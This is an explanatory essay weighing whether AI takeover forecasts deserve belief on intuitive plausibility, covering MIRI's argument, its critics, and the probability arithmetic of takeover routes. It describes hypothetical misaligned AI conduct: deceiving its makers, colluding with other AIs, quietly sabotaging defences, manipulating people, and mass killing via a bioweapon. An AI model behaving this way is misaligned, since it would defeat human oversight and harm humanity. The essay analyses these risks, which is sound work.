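# Should hard-to-test predictions of AI takeover be accepted on intuitive plausibility?

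## What the disagreement is about

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anybody dies. The modern case for expecting one comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines keep getting better at improving themselves, and from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton has called a 10% chance of extinction within twenty years reasonable, and on another occasion put the risk above 50%. The research leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit,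 puts it above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. MIRI's *The Problem* gives these figures along with the institute's argument. Many well-informed people, however, think the prospect has no basis.

Nobody has seen an AI takeover, and nobody can safely stage one, so both sides rely on what sounds believable. Some people who expect a takeover therefore have to choose between the argument they believe and one their audience will accept. Suppose a speaker thinks a takeover would most likely happen through an AI designing microscopic machines that copy themselves until they are everywhere. MIRI expects a hostile AI to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, because small things can run experiments and multiply faster, but most audiences will find this incredible. The speaker also has a tamer argument for the same conclusion, in which companies hand over more and more of their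 work to AI systems until people can no longer take it back. She can test neither argument before a takeover happens. The disagreement is about which argument she should use, and whether a listener who hears only the tamer one should accept it because it sounds right.

### The parties

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the starkest case for the danger of AI takeover in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a fictional story about an AI called Sable. MIRI staff maintain a long online supplement that answers objections chapter by chapter. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued for the same danger from less extreme assumptions. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, sees a real risk that AI wipes out humanity by the early 2030s or sooner.

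On the other side, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote "Why AI Will Save the World" because he thought the world had gone hysterical, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi also regards forecasts of AI takeover as baseless speculation. Another philosopher, Dan Williams, takes a middle position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He is sceptical by default but knows of no decisive argument against the people he doubts.

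### The bare argument

Critics have trouble finding a fixed target. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to, and they treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to one. Still, most versions share a skeleton:

1. Unless something stops them, people will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking.
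2. A superintelligence will pursue goals. It will keep steering events towards some outcome and work around whatever gets in the way.
3. Its goals will be misaligned, which is to say that they will differ from the ones its makers intended.
4. Control over people and resources helps with almost any goal, and a superintelligence will be able to take it.

If all four steps hold, a takeover follows. The steps do not specify a *route*, which is a particular sequence of events by which a takeover could happen, such as one involving a weapon, virus or microscopic machine. The *outcome claim* is that takeover would happen under stated conditions, by whatever route. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) compress the argument further, to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They deliberately decline to weigh military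 weapons against an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment as the means.

Cappelen and colleagues use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. They exclude a milder case in which AI systems hold political power but let people live much as they please, though that would still be a takeover if humans had not wanted it. MIRI's 90% and Hinton's 10% are figures for extinction, not for takeover in this wider sense.

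MIRI gives reasons for each step. In support of the claim that superintelligence will be built, it points out that AI has rarely paused at human level in any one skill. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to being able to beat any human player. MIRI suggests that a superintelligence would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than people do. It estimates that such a nation would make two hundred years of scientific progress a week. That estimate is too generous, because the nation would only do two hundred years of thinking in that time, and MIRI later admits that experiments take time and that technology would not speed up in proportion.

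Some critics reject this step. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, states that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, are unable to create superintelligent AI. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) compares the chain of reasoning from Good and Bostrom with the record of 2023 to 2025, finds no sustained self-improvement and no intractable lethal misalignment, and describes current models as "narrow, statistically trained artefacts". But Williams recounts that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The evaluation group METR also judged that AI itself was probably behind most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models. "Narrow" is therefore no longer an accurate description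 of current models, though neither event is evidence of lethal misalignment. Cappelen and colleagues discuss another doubt, that intelligence may not be a single quantity that a machine could have more of. They answer that the danger does not depend on whether it is, since AI of roughly human ability might be enough to threaten humanity.

MIRI calls a system goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but keeps playing toward a win, switching plans when an opponent blocks one. MIRI argues that long, difficult projects require this kind of behavior. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) gives similar reasons to expect goal-oriented systems. Grace writes that such systems are worth money and that training may produce them even when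 nobody intends it, then looks for flaws in these reasons.

MIRI argues that the goals would come out wrong because developers, who train today's systems by rewarding behaviour they can observe, have no way to install a particular aim or to check that it is there. It compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food. That taste helped people pass on their genes until they invented junk food. This is only an analogy, and MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection.

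The reasoning behind the last step is that an AI pursuing almost any goal will do better if nobody can switch it off, rewrite its goal or build a rival. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc (2025) disputes this step, replying that Cappelen and colleagues fail to show that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity at all. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that they may be unable to settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The skeleton argument has no step for the last question, so it leaves out the years before such a system, when accidents might frighten governments into a ban or engineers might learn from weaker systems.

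### Why neither side can run the test

The argument concerns AI systems that do not yet exist. Once they do, the decisive experiment would be to give one a real chance to take over and see what it does, but if the forecast is right, the experiment would cause the takeover. Safer experiments may mislead, because a capable system could behave differently when it has no real chance to take over. MIRI compares these safer experiments to judging whether a candidate would abuse high office by watching that person play a board game.

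People disagree about whether humanity gets only one try. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down opinions voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. One comparison is between the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree about the present state of the technology. LeCun expects gradual development in which every breakthrough leads to a countermeasure, while Yampolskiy holds that there is no second chance with existential risks. If LeCun is right, early failures will be survivable and people will be able to test the forecast a piece at a time.

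Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk among guests on one podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of opposing conclusions from different speakers and judged that in 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions could not both be true. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. Guests on one podcast are hardly a fair sample of experts, and the reasons people give on air may not be why they hold their beliefs. Still, the result helps explain why news about today's models so seldom settles the debate. Speakers also left about a third of their causal premises unstated, so listeners have to fill the gaps with whatever seems natural.

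A confident denial of AI takeover is just as hard to test as the prediction, so the difficulty of testing does not favour the sceptics by default. Häggström (2017) makes this point about a neighbouring question, whether superintelligence is within human reach by 2100. By his account, two computer scientists, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, had argued at a seminar as though the answer were "no" until somebody built one, just as "all swans are white" stands until a black one turns up in the philosopher Karl Popper's example. Häggström imagines an opponent who reverses the demand and assumes that superintelligence is attainable until someone shows a proven, insurmountable obstacle. He thinks both sides are cheating, and that the probability of each hypothesis has to be based on evidence.

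An online discussion the week before had prompted Häggström to write this. Somebody asked whether Dubhashi and Lappin had considered that even a fairly small probability that superintelligence is attainable might deserve attention, given the stakes. Dubhashi answered sarcastically that they had also ignored the chance that the particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that the probability of a collider disaster was tiny, but nobody had produced comparable arguments about AI. So people can be confident in denying a prediction before it is tested, provided that someone gives a strong argument against it. Even if both sides bear the same burden of proof, evidence and background knowledge may make one side much more probable.

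Cappelen and colleagues ask the optimist to say how humanity survives. They find four main ways: the science proves too hard, humanity bans the research, powerful AI turns out to have goals that leave people unharmed, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Each is a layer of protection, and humanity survives if any one of them holds. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that all four fail, found by multiplying each layer's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6%. If each has a 70% chance, it is below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out any significant risk. These figures favor the optimist more than that conclusion suggests, unless a single cause, such as a race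 between companies, weakens several layers together.

A figure like 6% also shows why the wording of the claim matters. Häggström reports meeting professors of science who could not distinguish "X will happen" from "there is a risk that X happens". Someone who gives takeover a 20% chance should reject the first statement and accept the second. Rejecting the second as well requires far more confidence that takeover won't happen.

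### Two senses of "plausible"

People use "plausible" to mean either that a claim sounds believable to a given audience before anybody has analysed it, which is its *intuitive plausibility*, or that the claim is reasonably probable on the evidence. A claim can be probable without sounding believable. For example, in a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even, but most people who hear this for the first time think that figure is far too high. Intuitive plausibility also changes with the audience. An argument that sounds believable to engineers at a conference may sound unbelievable to people at a town hall, even though the evidence for it is the same.

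In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks this confusion has done damage, because many people who find it implausible that a rogue superintelligence would escape human control then dismiss all existential risk from AI. They also dismiss dangers that Nielsen considers more fundamental, such as cheap access to destructive technology.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a split among campaigners. Incrementalists think a moderate message preserves access to government and industry, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of hedging and might respond to a blunt one. Each side sincerely believes its own message and, conveniently, also thinks it is the more persuasive one. Which message persuades better is a question about audiences, and the answer would not change the probability of a takeover.

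### Updating by odds

Deciding how much an observation should change a probability takes one piece of arithmetic. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

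Suppose a garage sees 100 cars on a cold morning, 20 with a failing battery and 80 with a sound one. The odds that any given car has a failing battery are 1 to 4. If 60% of the cars with failing batteries start slowly, and 30% of the others do, the likelihood ratio for a slow start is 2. When a car starts slowly, its odds of having a failing battery therefore double from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. Counting cars gives the same answer, since 12 cars with failing batteries and 24 with sound ones start slowly, and 12 out of 36 is a third.

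A mechanic who suspects a bad battery only because bad batteries cause slow starts has considered half of the likelihood ratio. The other half is how often cars with good batteries start slowly. If they do so equally often, the ratio is 1 and the slow start is no evidence of a bad battery, however well a bad battery would explain it.

The listener in the opening puzzle can make the same mistake. The tame argument sounds right, but that should raise the listener's odds of a takeover only if true conclusions come with right-sounding arguments more often than false ones do. If the speaker picked from her arguments the one this audience would find easiest to believe, she would probably have found one that sounded right whether or not a takeover was coming, so the likelihood ratio for the feeling alone moves closer to 1.

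## Separating the predicted outcome from the route to it

Someone who warns of an AI takeover may be predicting the outcome itself or one particular route to it. A listener can find out which by asking whether they would still expect a takeover if part of that route were impossible. The speaker in the earlier example expected a takeover through microscopic machines that copy themselves. If she would still expect one after learning that such machines can't work, they were only an illustration, and proving them impossible doesn't refute her forecast. If she would drop the forecast, it was never more probable than the machines working.

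### Easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares mean to predict an outcome. They distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls" in the introduction to their book, which Quirk quotes at length in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* An outcome is an easy call when almost all routes lead to it. For example, a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers the player will pick or which will come up, and an ice cube will melt in hot water even though nobody can follow each molecule. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is an easy call that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but a hard call how it would attack.

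The principle is sound, but it is hard to know when it applies. We can predict that a lottery ticket will lose because we can count the possible tickets, and that ice will melt because people have often watched it melt. In the book's chess example, a beginner cannot foresee Stockfish's moves but can foresee losing, because Stockfish has a long record of wins under fixed rules. Superintelligence has no such record, and nobody has counted the routes that lead from today's AI to the future. The claim that almost all routes end in takeover therefore needs an argument. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page of the book's online supplement, where they write that their case rests on the general arguments, not on the details of their story.

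Predictions that seem easy can also fail. The book gives the example of Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her plane broke up in mid-air in 1972, though anyone would have predicted her death. Quirk thinks the comparison with physics suggests a certainty close to that of natural law, which few readers will share. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to. A listener should judge these two predictions separately, because an argument about what an AI could do isn't evidence of what it would want.

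The supplement offers three other ways the book's story could have begun. In one, a breakthrough lets AI systems learn throughout their lives. In another, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and AI spreads through the economy until the systems could cut humans out if they acted together. These openings differ in date and technology, so they are good evidence that the forecast does not depend on either, but they do not vary the AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the optimistic stories they hear usually make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. A sceptic would do better to question how hard AI is to align and how powerful it would be than to question the plot.

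### What each detail costs

A story with many details is less probable than most people feel it to be. Adding a detail can lower the story's probability or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Suppose a takeover story has eight details, each with an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If each detail has a 90% chance, it is about 43%.

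Detail can still make a story feel more likely. "An ice storm will crack one of the supports and the bridge will close this winter" cannot be more probable than "the bridge will close this winter", because the bridge closes in every winter that makes the longer statement true. But the longer statement supplies a cause, which is easy to picture. Psychologists call the mistake of rating the longer statement as more probable the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some people find the danger much more real once they vividly imagine one path to ruin. Someone who has just heard such a story should ask how much of their new worry comes from an argument and how much from the picture.

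Multiplying the probabilities of separate stages can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six hurdles and gave Trump roughly even odds of clearing each. By the following March, prediction markets put the chance at 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* breaks that 75% into roughly an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Many careful people would have thought those numbers overconfident. Yudkowsky warns that anyone who refuses to use such high numbers can make any event look improbable by listing enough stages.

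A recent dispute about AI shows how much hangs on this. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and named five ways in which humanity might escape:

| Way of escaping | Chance that it works if the earlier ones have failed |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds such AI | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% |
| Better alignment methods make it safe | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut it down | 60% |
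| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog considers even that figure appalling. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that it is far too low. He argues that people who estimate in stages seldom revise their later numbers enough. If ordinary training has failed, alignment has turned out to be hard, so the 70% chance given to better methods should fall. He also argues that the list leaves out other ways to lose, such as people gradually giving up control to keep up with competitors.

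Harms also uses the same trick in reverse. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which sounds generous, the chance of disaster over the century is 63%. Neither this figure nor the earlier 2.6% deserves much trust. If the three middle figures in the table each fall by twenty points, the 2.6% becomes about 11%, and it would be hard to show that one set of guesses is better than the other.

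### Adding up the routes

A predicted outcome needs only one route to succeed, so each additional possible route makes it more likely. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used this reasoning in a reply to critics to explain why AI might arrive later than in its story. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. Each is more likely not to happen, so none belongs in a story about the most likely future. But if the three are independent, meaning that one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one is 66%.

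Takeover can be much more likely than any single route to it. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. This is the best reply to a critic who finds each route far-fetched and concludes that takeover must be far-fetched too.

The argument that AI takeover is likely because it could happen in many ways has two weaknesses. First, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who slightly overestimates the chance of each route will greatly overestimate the total. If there are ten independent routes, each with a true chance of 2%, and the speaker says 5% for each, she will put the total at 40% instead of 18%. Few people could tell from how a story sounds whether its chance is 2% or 5%. Second, speakers seldom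 do this sum aloud. They say that there are many ways it could happen and leave the audience to imagine a large total.

The other weakness is more serious. Routes to takeover are not independent, because they have assumptions in common. A *shared premise* is an assumption that every proposed route needs, such as that the AI has goals its makers did not intend. Suppose a listener gives that premise a 10% chance and thinks that, if it holds, each of ten routes has a 30% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then 97% if the premise holds, but only 9.7% overall, because the premise itself is unlikely to hold.

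| What the listener believes | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| Premise at 10%, one route | 3% |
| Premise at 10%, ten routes | 9.7% |
| Premise at 10%, a hundred routes | just under 10% |
| Premise at 10%, ten routes, then a critic refutes one completely | 9.6% |
| Premise at 5%, ten routes | 4.9% |
| Premise at 80%, ten routes | 78% |

Adding stories cannot raise the total probability above the probability of the premise they share. A speaker who answers doubt about the premise with an eleventh story is wasting her time, and so is a critic who refutes one story out of ten. The last row suggests that MIRI and its critics get so little from arguing about weapons because a person at 78% and a person at 10% can agree about every route.

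### Finding the shared premises

One way to find a shared premise is to write out several routes and see what recurs. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes doing this in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues hypothesised that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove themselves wrong by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through disease or climate change, though either would be immensely hard to carry out.

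All the scenarios required the AI to do four things: aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, both get people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI that did not do all four would fail.

These premises are needed for extinction, but takeover requires less. An AI that ruled over living people could keep relying on their labour, so it would not need the fourth premise. It may not need persuasion either. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be good at manipulating people but says its overall forecast would not change if AI lacked this skill. Before accepting that all takeover stories share a premise, a listener should try to tell one without it.

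A prediction of takeover depends more on the AI's goals than on any particular route. Grace imagines a world full of capable AI systems that plan strategy for a supermarket chain, make films or direct traffic, and behave much like a person trying to do those jobs. None of them aims to reshape the world for the sake of its task. An AI in that world might be able to build a terrible weapon but never do so, and every story of takeover through weapons, hacking or persuasion would fail because the AIs lack the goals that would lead them to attempt it. Grace thinks the pressure towards more single-minded systems is real but that nobody knows how strong it is.

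### An early dispute over the routes

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky each published an account of how a takeover might happen. Cotra described many copies of one AI doing research and producing decades' worth of innovation in months. Yudkowsky described an AI that gets unwitting people to help it build microscopic machines. Karnofsky described a takeover without superintelligence, in which a huge population of roughly human-level AI systems earns money, recruits human allies and acquires military equipment.

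A critic raised practical objections to all three that year. More minds do not reliably speed up science, since the number of papers published each year had grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without progress clearly accelerating. New technology needs factories, materials and repeated testing as well as ideas. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten to build and fit out. An AI that communicates by text or video might also struggle to inspire the loyalty that conquerors have depended on.

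The point about factories most weakens Yudkowsky's route, which requires building an unknown technology quickly and in secret. It weakens a gradual handover much less, because AI systems would have the years that a fighter jet takes to build. The doubt about faster science comes closer to challenging a premise that the routes share, but only for sudden takeovers. Grace's outline of the case for AI risk allows for a rapid victory or a slow accumulation of power, either of which would be enough.

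Part of the critique has held up poorly. The critic doubted that an AI could get better at science as quickly as AlphaZero got better at Go, because an AI cannot practise science by playing against itself. Four years later, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematics needs no laboratory and a proof is quick to check, so that success is weak evidence of how long an AI would take to develop and manufacture a new machine.

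### Three unsettled questions

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Kraus's Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is more useful to someone judging the prediction, because its three questions are mostly about what the routes to takeover have in common.

The difficulty of alignment, Kraus's first question, is a shared premise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers, all fields in which small mistakes can be ruinous. Kraus answers that comparisons can be chosen to suit either side. He notes, for instance, that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed from fairly harmless chat assistants. He also doubts the analogy with evolution, since no engineer could pause evolution, test the result and make changes. His main hope is that AI systems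 will help with alignment research while they are still too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that could help with the research without being dangerous, and nobody has yet ruled this out.

The second question, whether a misaligned AI would win, depends partly on a premise that all the takeover stories share and partly on the route each one describes. Better security at biology laboratories would block one step in the story of Sable, the AI in the book, but would not affect other stories. Having cheap AI models read everything that a stronger model writes and remembers, however, would make any secret plot harder. Kraus also points out that a new superintelligence might face billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents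 to side with one another against humans, so the argument again depends on alignment.

The third question is about the years before the first superhuman system. Every route requires that nobody stops the process in time, and Kraus thinks the story makes this condition too easy to meet. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. Real AI has since reached the first of these milestones, and by then outside evaluators such as METR were already studying the developer's models. That is evidence against one detail of the story, but it would be evidence against the outcome only if the scrutiny were good enough to stop a dangerous system, which is much harder to know. Kraus's stronger point is that Yudkowsky and Soares never clearly explain why there should be a clean break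 between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to win. Without such a break, engineers could learn from each generation how to make the next one safer, and every route would become less likely.

### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

Others had already debated Kraus's second question in detail. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, their best-guess scenario for the next few years. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI wins the trust of the US government and of the company that built it, then kills almost everybody with a biological attack in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepted most of the scenario for the sake of argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) but disputed this ending.

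His longest objection concerns the biological attack. He argues that cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and stronger immune defences would make a sudden and total victory unlikely. He still expects such an attack to harm people, but thinks a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. Even if this objection is right, it applies to only one route to takeover.

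Buterin then considers how an AI might get round these defences, either by hacking them or by persuading people that they did not need any. He expects developers with equally good tools to prevent hacking by finding the flaws in critical software before they release it. He wants people to guard against persuasion by having AI of their own, loyal to them, check what they are told. These are again objections to particular routes, and the second matters little to forecasters who say that their prediction does not depend on persuasion.

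All of Buterin's defences rely on the broader claim that defenders will have powerful AI too. He says that in the scenario the leading AI gains "godlike" powers while everybody else's abilities stay roughly where they were, even though the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors and filters into buildings. The routes to takeover all assume that defenders will lack comparable AI. If that assumption is false, every route becomes harder, including any that nobody has thought of yet.

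In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular takeover strategy, and that a rival company with an aligned AI could prepare quickly enough. He also thought that real events would be messier than his story. But he kept his premise, expecting power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist. He thought even a six-month lead would probably be too much for a rival to overcome, and that the work of making an AI trustworthy would put a careful company more than three months behind. In this ending of the scenario, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no loyal AI to distribute.

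In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski argued that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can describe, and that if all the best AI systems were allied, they could quietly do poor work on whatever defence mattered most. Tom Davidson answered that people could ask human experts to list promising defences and grow suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that such suspicion would ever lead people to agree that the AI was hostile. Davidson also thought a six-month lag was tolerable because physical infrastructure takes years to build. Lukas Finnveden suggested that several misaligned superintelligences might divide the world among themselves, and Davidson asked why one of them would not inform on the others in return for a deal with humans.

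By this point, hardly anyone was arguing about the biological attack. The main disagreement was over whether anyone besides the leader would have an AI that was both powerful and aligned with humanity. Comparable AI helps the defenders only if it is aligned, and Buterin had deliberately set aside whether superintelligent AI is dangerous by default, so his essay establishes less than it seems to.

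Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have since accepted a version of his hope as a fifth way for humanity to survive, after the philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that they had missed it. Suppose, in their simple model, that each superintelligence has a 20% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 20% chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, about a fifth of them will be aligned, and humanity will survive with about a fifth of the world's resources. They note that this could go wrong if the AI systems fight, if the misaligned ones find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, or if the aligned ones are weaker. Demski's remark that AI companies all use similar methods and data suggests another problem. If one company's AI turns out misaligned, the others' probably will too, and then having many of them is little better than having one.

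The route still matters for deciding what to do. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) observes that a measure against one scenario can make another worse. For example, restricting advanced models to governments and trusted companies is meant to prevent misuse, but the fear that a few people will gain too much power is a reason to spread the models widely. Buterin's argument favours spreading them, and he warns that hostility to openly available AI becomes riskier if safety depends on nobody getting too far ahead. Kokotajlo agreed on this point but still expected the defenders to lose.

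## How much a sense of absurdity or plausibility should count

Many people reject predictions of AI takeover because the idea sounds absurd, before they have compared the ways it could happen. Others accept them because they have heard a version that sounds reasonable. Either feeling can be evidence, but its strength depends on how often true claims produce it compared with false ones.

### Putting a number on the feeling

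Suppose that of 1,000 claims about future technology, 100 are true and 900 are false. A listener who knows nothing else should give each claim a 10% chance of being true. Suppose also that 90% of the false claims sound absurd, and so do 60% of the true ones, because the future often surprises people. Then 810 false claims and 60 true ones sound absurd. A claim that sounds absurd therefore has 60 chances in 870 of being true, or about 7%, so sounding absurd should make very little difference to the listener's estimate.

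If only 10% of true claims sound absurd, a sense of absurdity should make a large difference. Only 10 of the 820 absurd-sounding claims are then true, so the probability that such a claim is true falls to about 1%. Anyone who dismisses takeover because it sounds absurd is assuming that true claims about the future rarely do.

The same calculation applies to plausibility. If 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones feel plausible, the listener accepts 80 of the 100 true claims and 450 of the 900 false ones. A claim that feels plausible then has about a 15% chance of being true, up from 10%, which is a small increase even though the listener feels persuaded.

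A listener can't find 60% of true claims absurd and 80% of them plausible at the same time. The two figures fit together if speakers state the claims bluntly in one case and find the most ordinary story for each claim in the other:

| How speakers present the claims | Listener's reaction | True claims, out of 100 | False claims, out of 900 | Chance that such a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
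| Bluntly | Absurd | 60 | 810 | 7% |
| Bluntly | Not absurd | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| With a tame story | Plausible | 80 | 450 | 15% |

With the tame stories, the listener finds 40 more true claims plausible, but also 360 more false ones. A claim that sounds plausible when stated bluntly has a 31% chance of being true. Once every speaker has found a tame story, a claim that sounds plausible is about half as likely to be true.

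### What anybody knows about the rates

These percentages are illustrations, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. That would take a list of forecasts made in advance, a record of how absurd each one sounded at the time, and the results. Some partial data comes from the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who in 1967 listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright scored the list in 2002, he found that about 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications had come true, but fewer than half of those in other fields had. We can't calculate either percentage from their list, because it included only what they expected and nobody had rated the items for absurdity. Still, the results suggest being careful about doubting forecasts about computers because forecasts of flying cars failed.

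Commentators on AI make much looser claims about the record of past predictions. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, thinks that over the past ten years of argument about AI, the experts who sounded reasonable kept getting the future wrong while those who sounded insane kept getting it right. He admits that he used to agree with the reasonable-sounding group. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, holds that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable.

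Both writers are right to care more about track records than about how people sound. But Bregman is talking about a small group who gave early warnings, while Ball is talking about an industry, so their claims may both be true. Anyone who picks a group after seeing the results can also make its record look as good or bad as they like.

### Where the feeling comes from

In an early essay, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky suggests that people judge an event improbable when it doesn't resemble what they expect from a situation. His examples include an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking. All four can seem absurd, but an unscrambling egg would defy thermodynamics, while a thinking machine would only be unlike the machines people grew up with.

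He accepts that the feeling is usually a good guide. Most objects fall when dropped, though a helium balloon doesn't. He thinks the feeling misleads people when they know a deeper law that explains the exception, when they have good abstract evidence against their first impression, and when the familiar pattern is likely to change. Forecasts decades ahead often have this last problem. But he doesn't conclude that anything might happen. Many twentieth-century events would have sounded absurd in the nineteenth century, but as far as anyone knows, none of them violated the conservation of energy.

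Even careful analysis relies partly on a sense of absurdity. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander wonders whether he was entitled to mock a Saudi plan for a city built as one enormously long skyscraper. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget. But that argument would assume that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everybody else, and his best defence of that assumption would be that the alternative is absurd. He also thinks it's a mistake to reject evolution because it seems absurd that monkeys could turn into humans. The difference, arguably, is that the assumption about building costs is a small claim about something people have seen many times. Analysis is useful because it replaces one large, unfamiliar judgement with several small, familiar ones.

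A less likely prediction can even feel more plausible. *Burdensome Details*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, describes a 1981 experiment on the conjunction fallacy that used predictions about President Reagan. 68% of the subjects thought he was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut money for local governments than to support unwed mothers. The cut sounded like Reagan, so adding it made the prediction feel more likely. A detail can legitimately change a listener's mind if it reveals a possibility she hadn't thought of, but then she should also raise her probability for the outcome without the detail.

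### "Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence"

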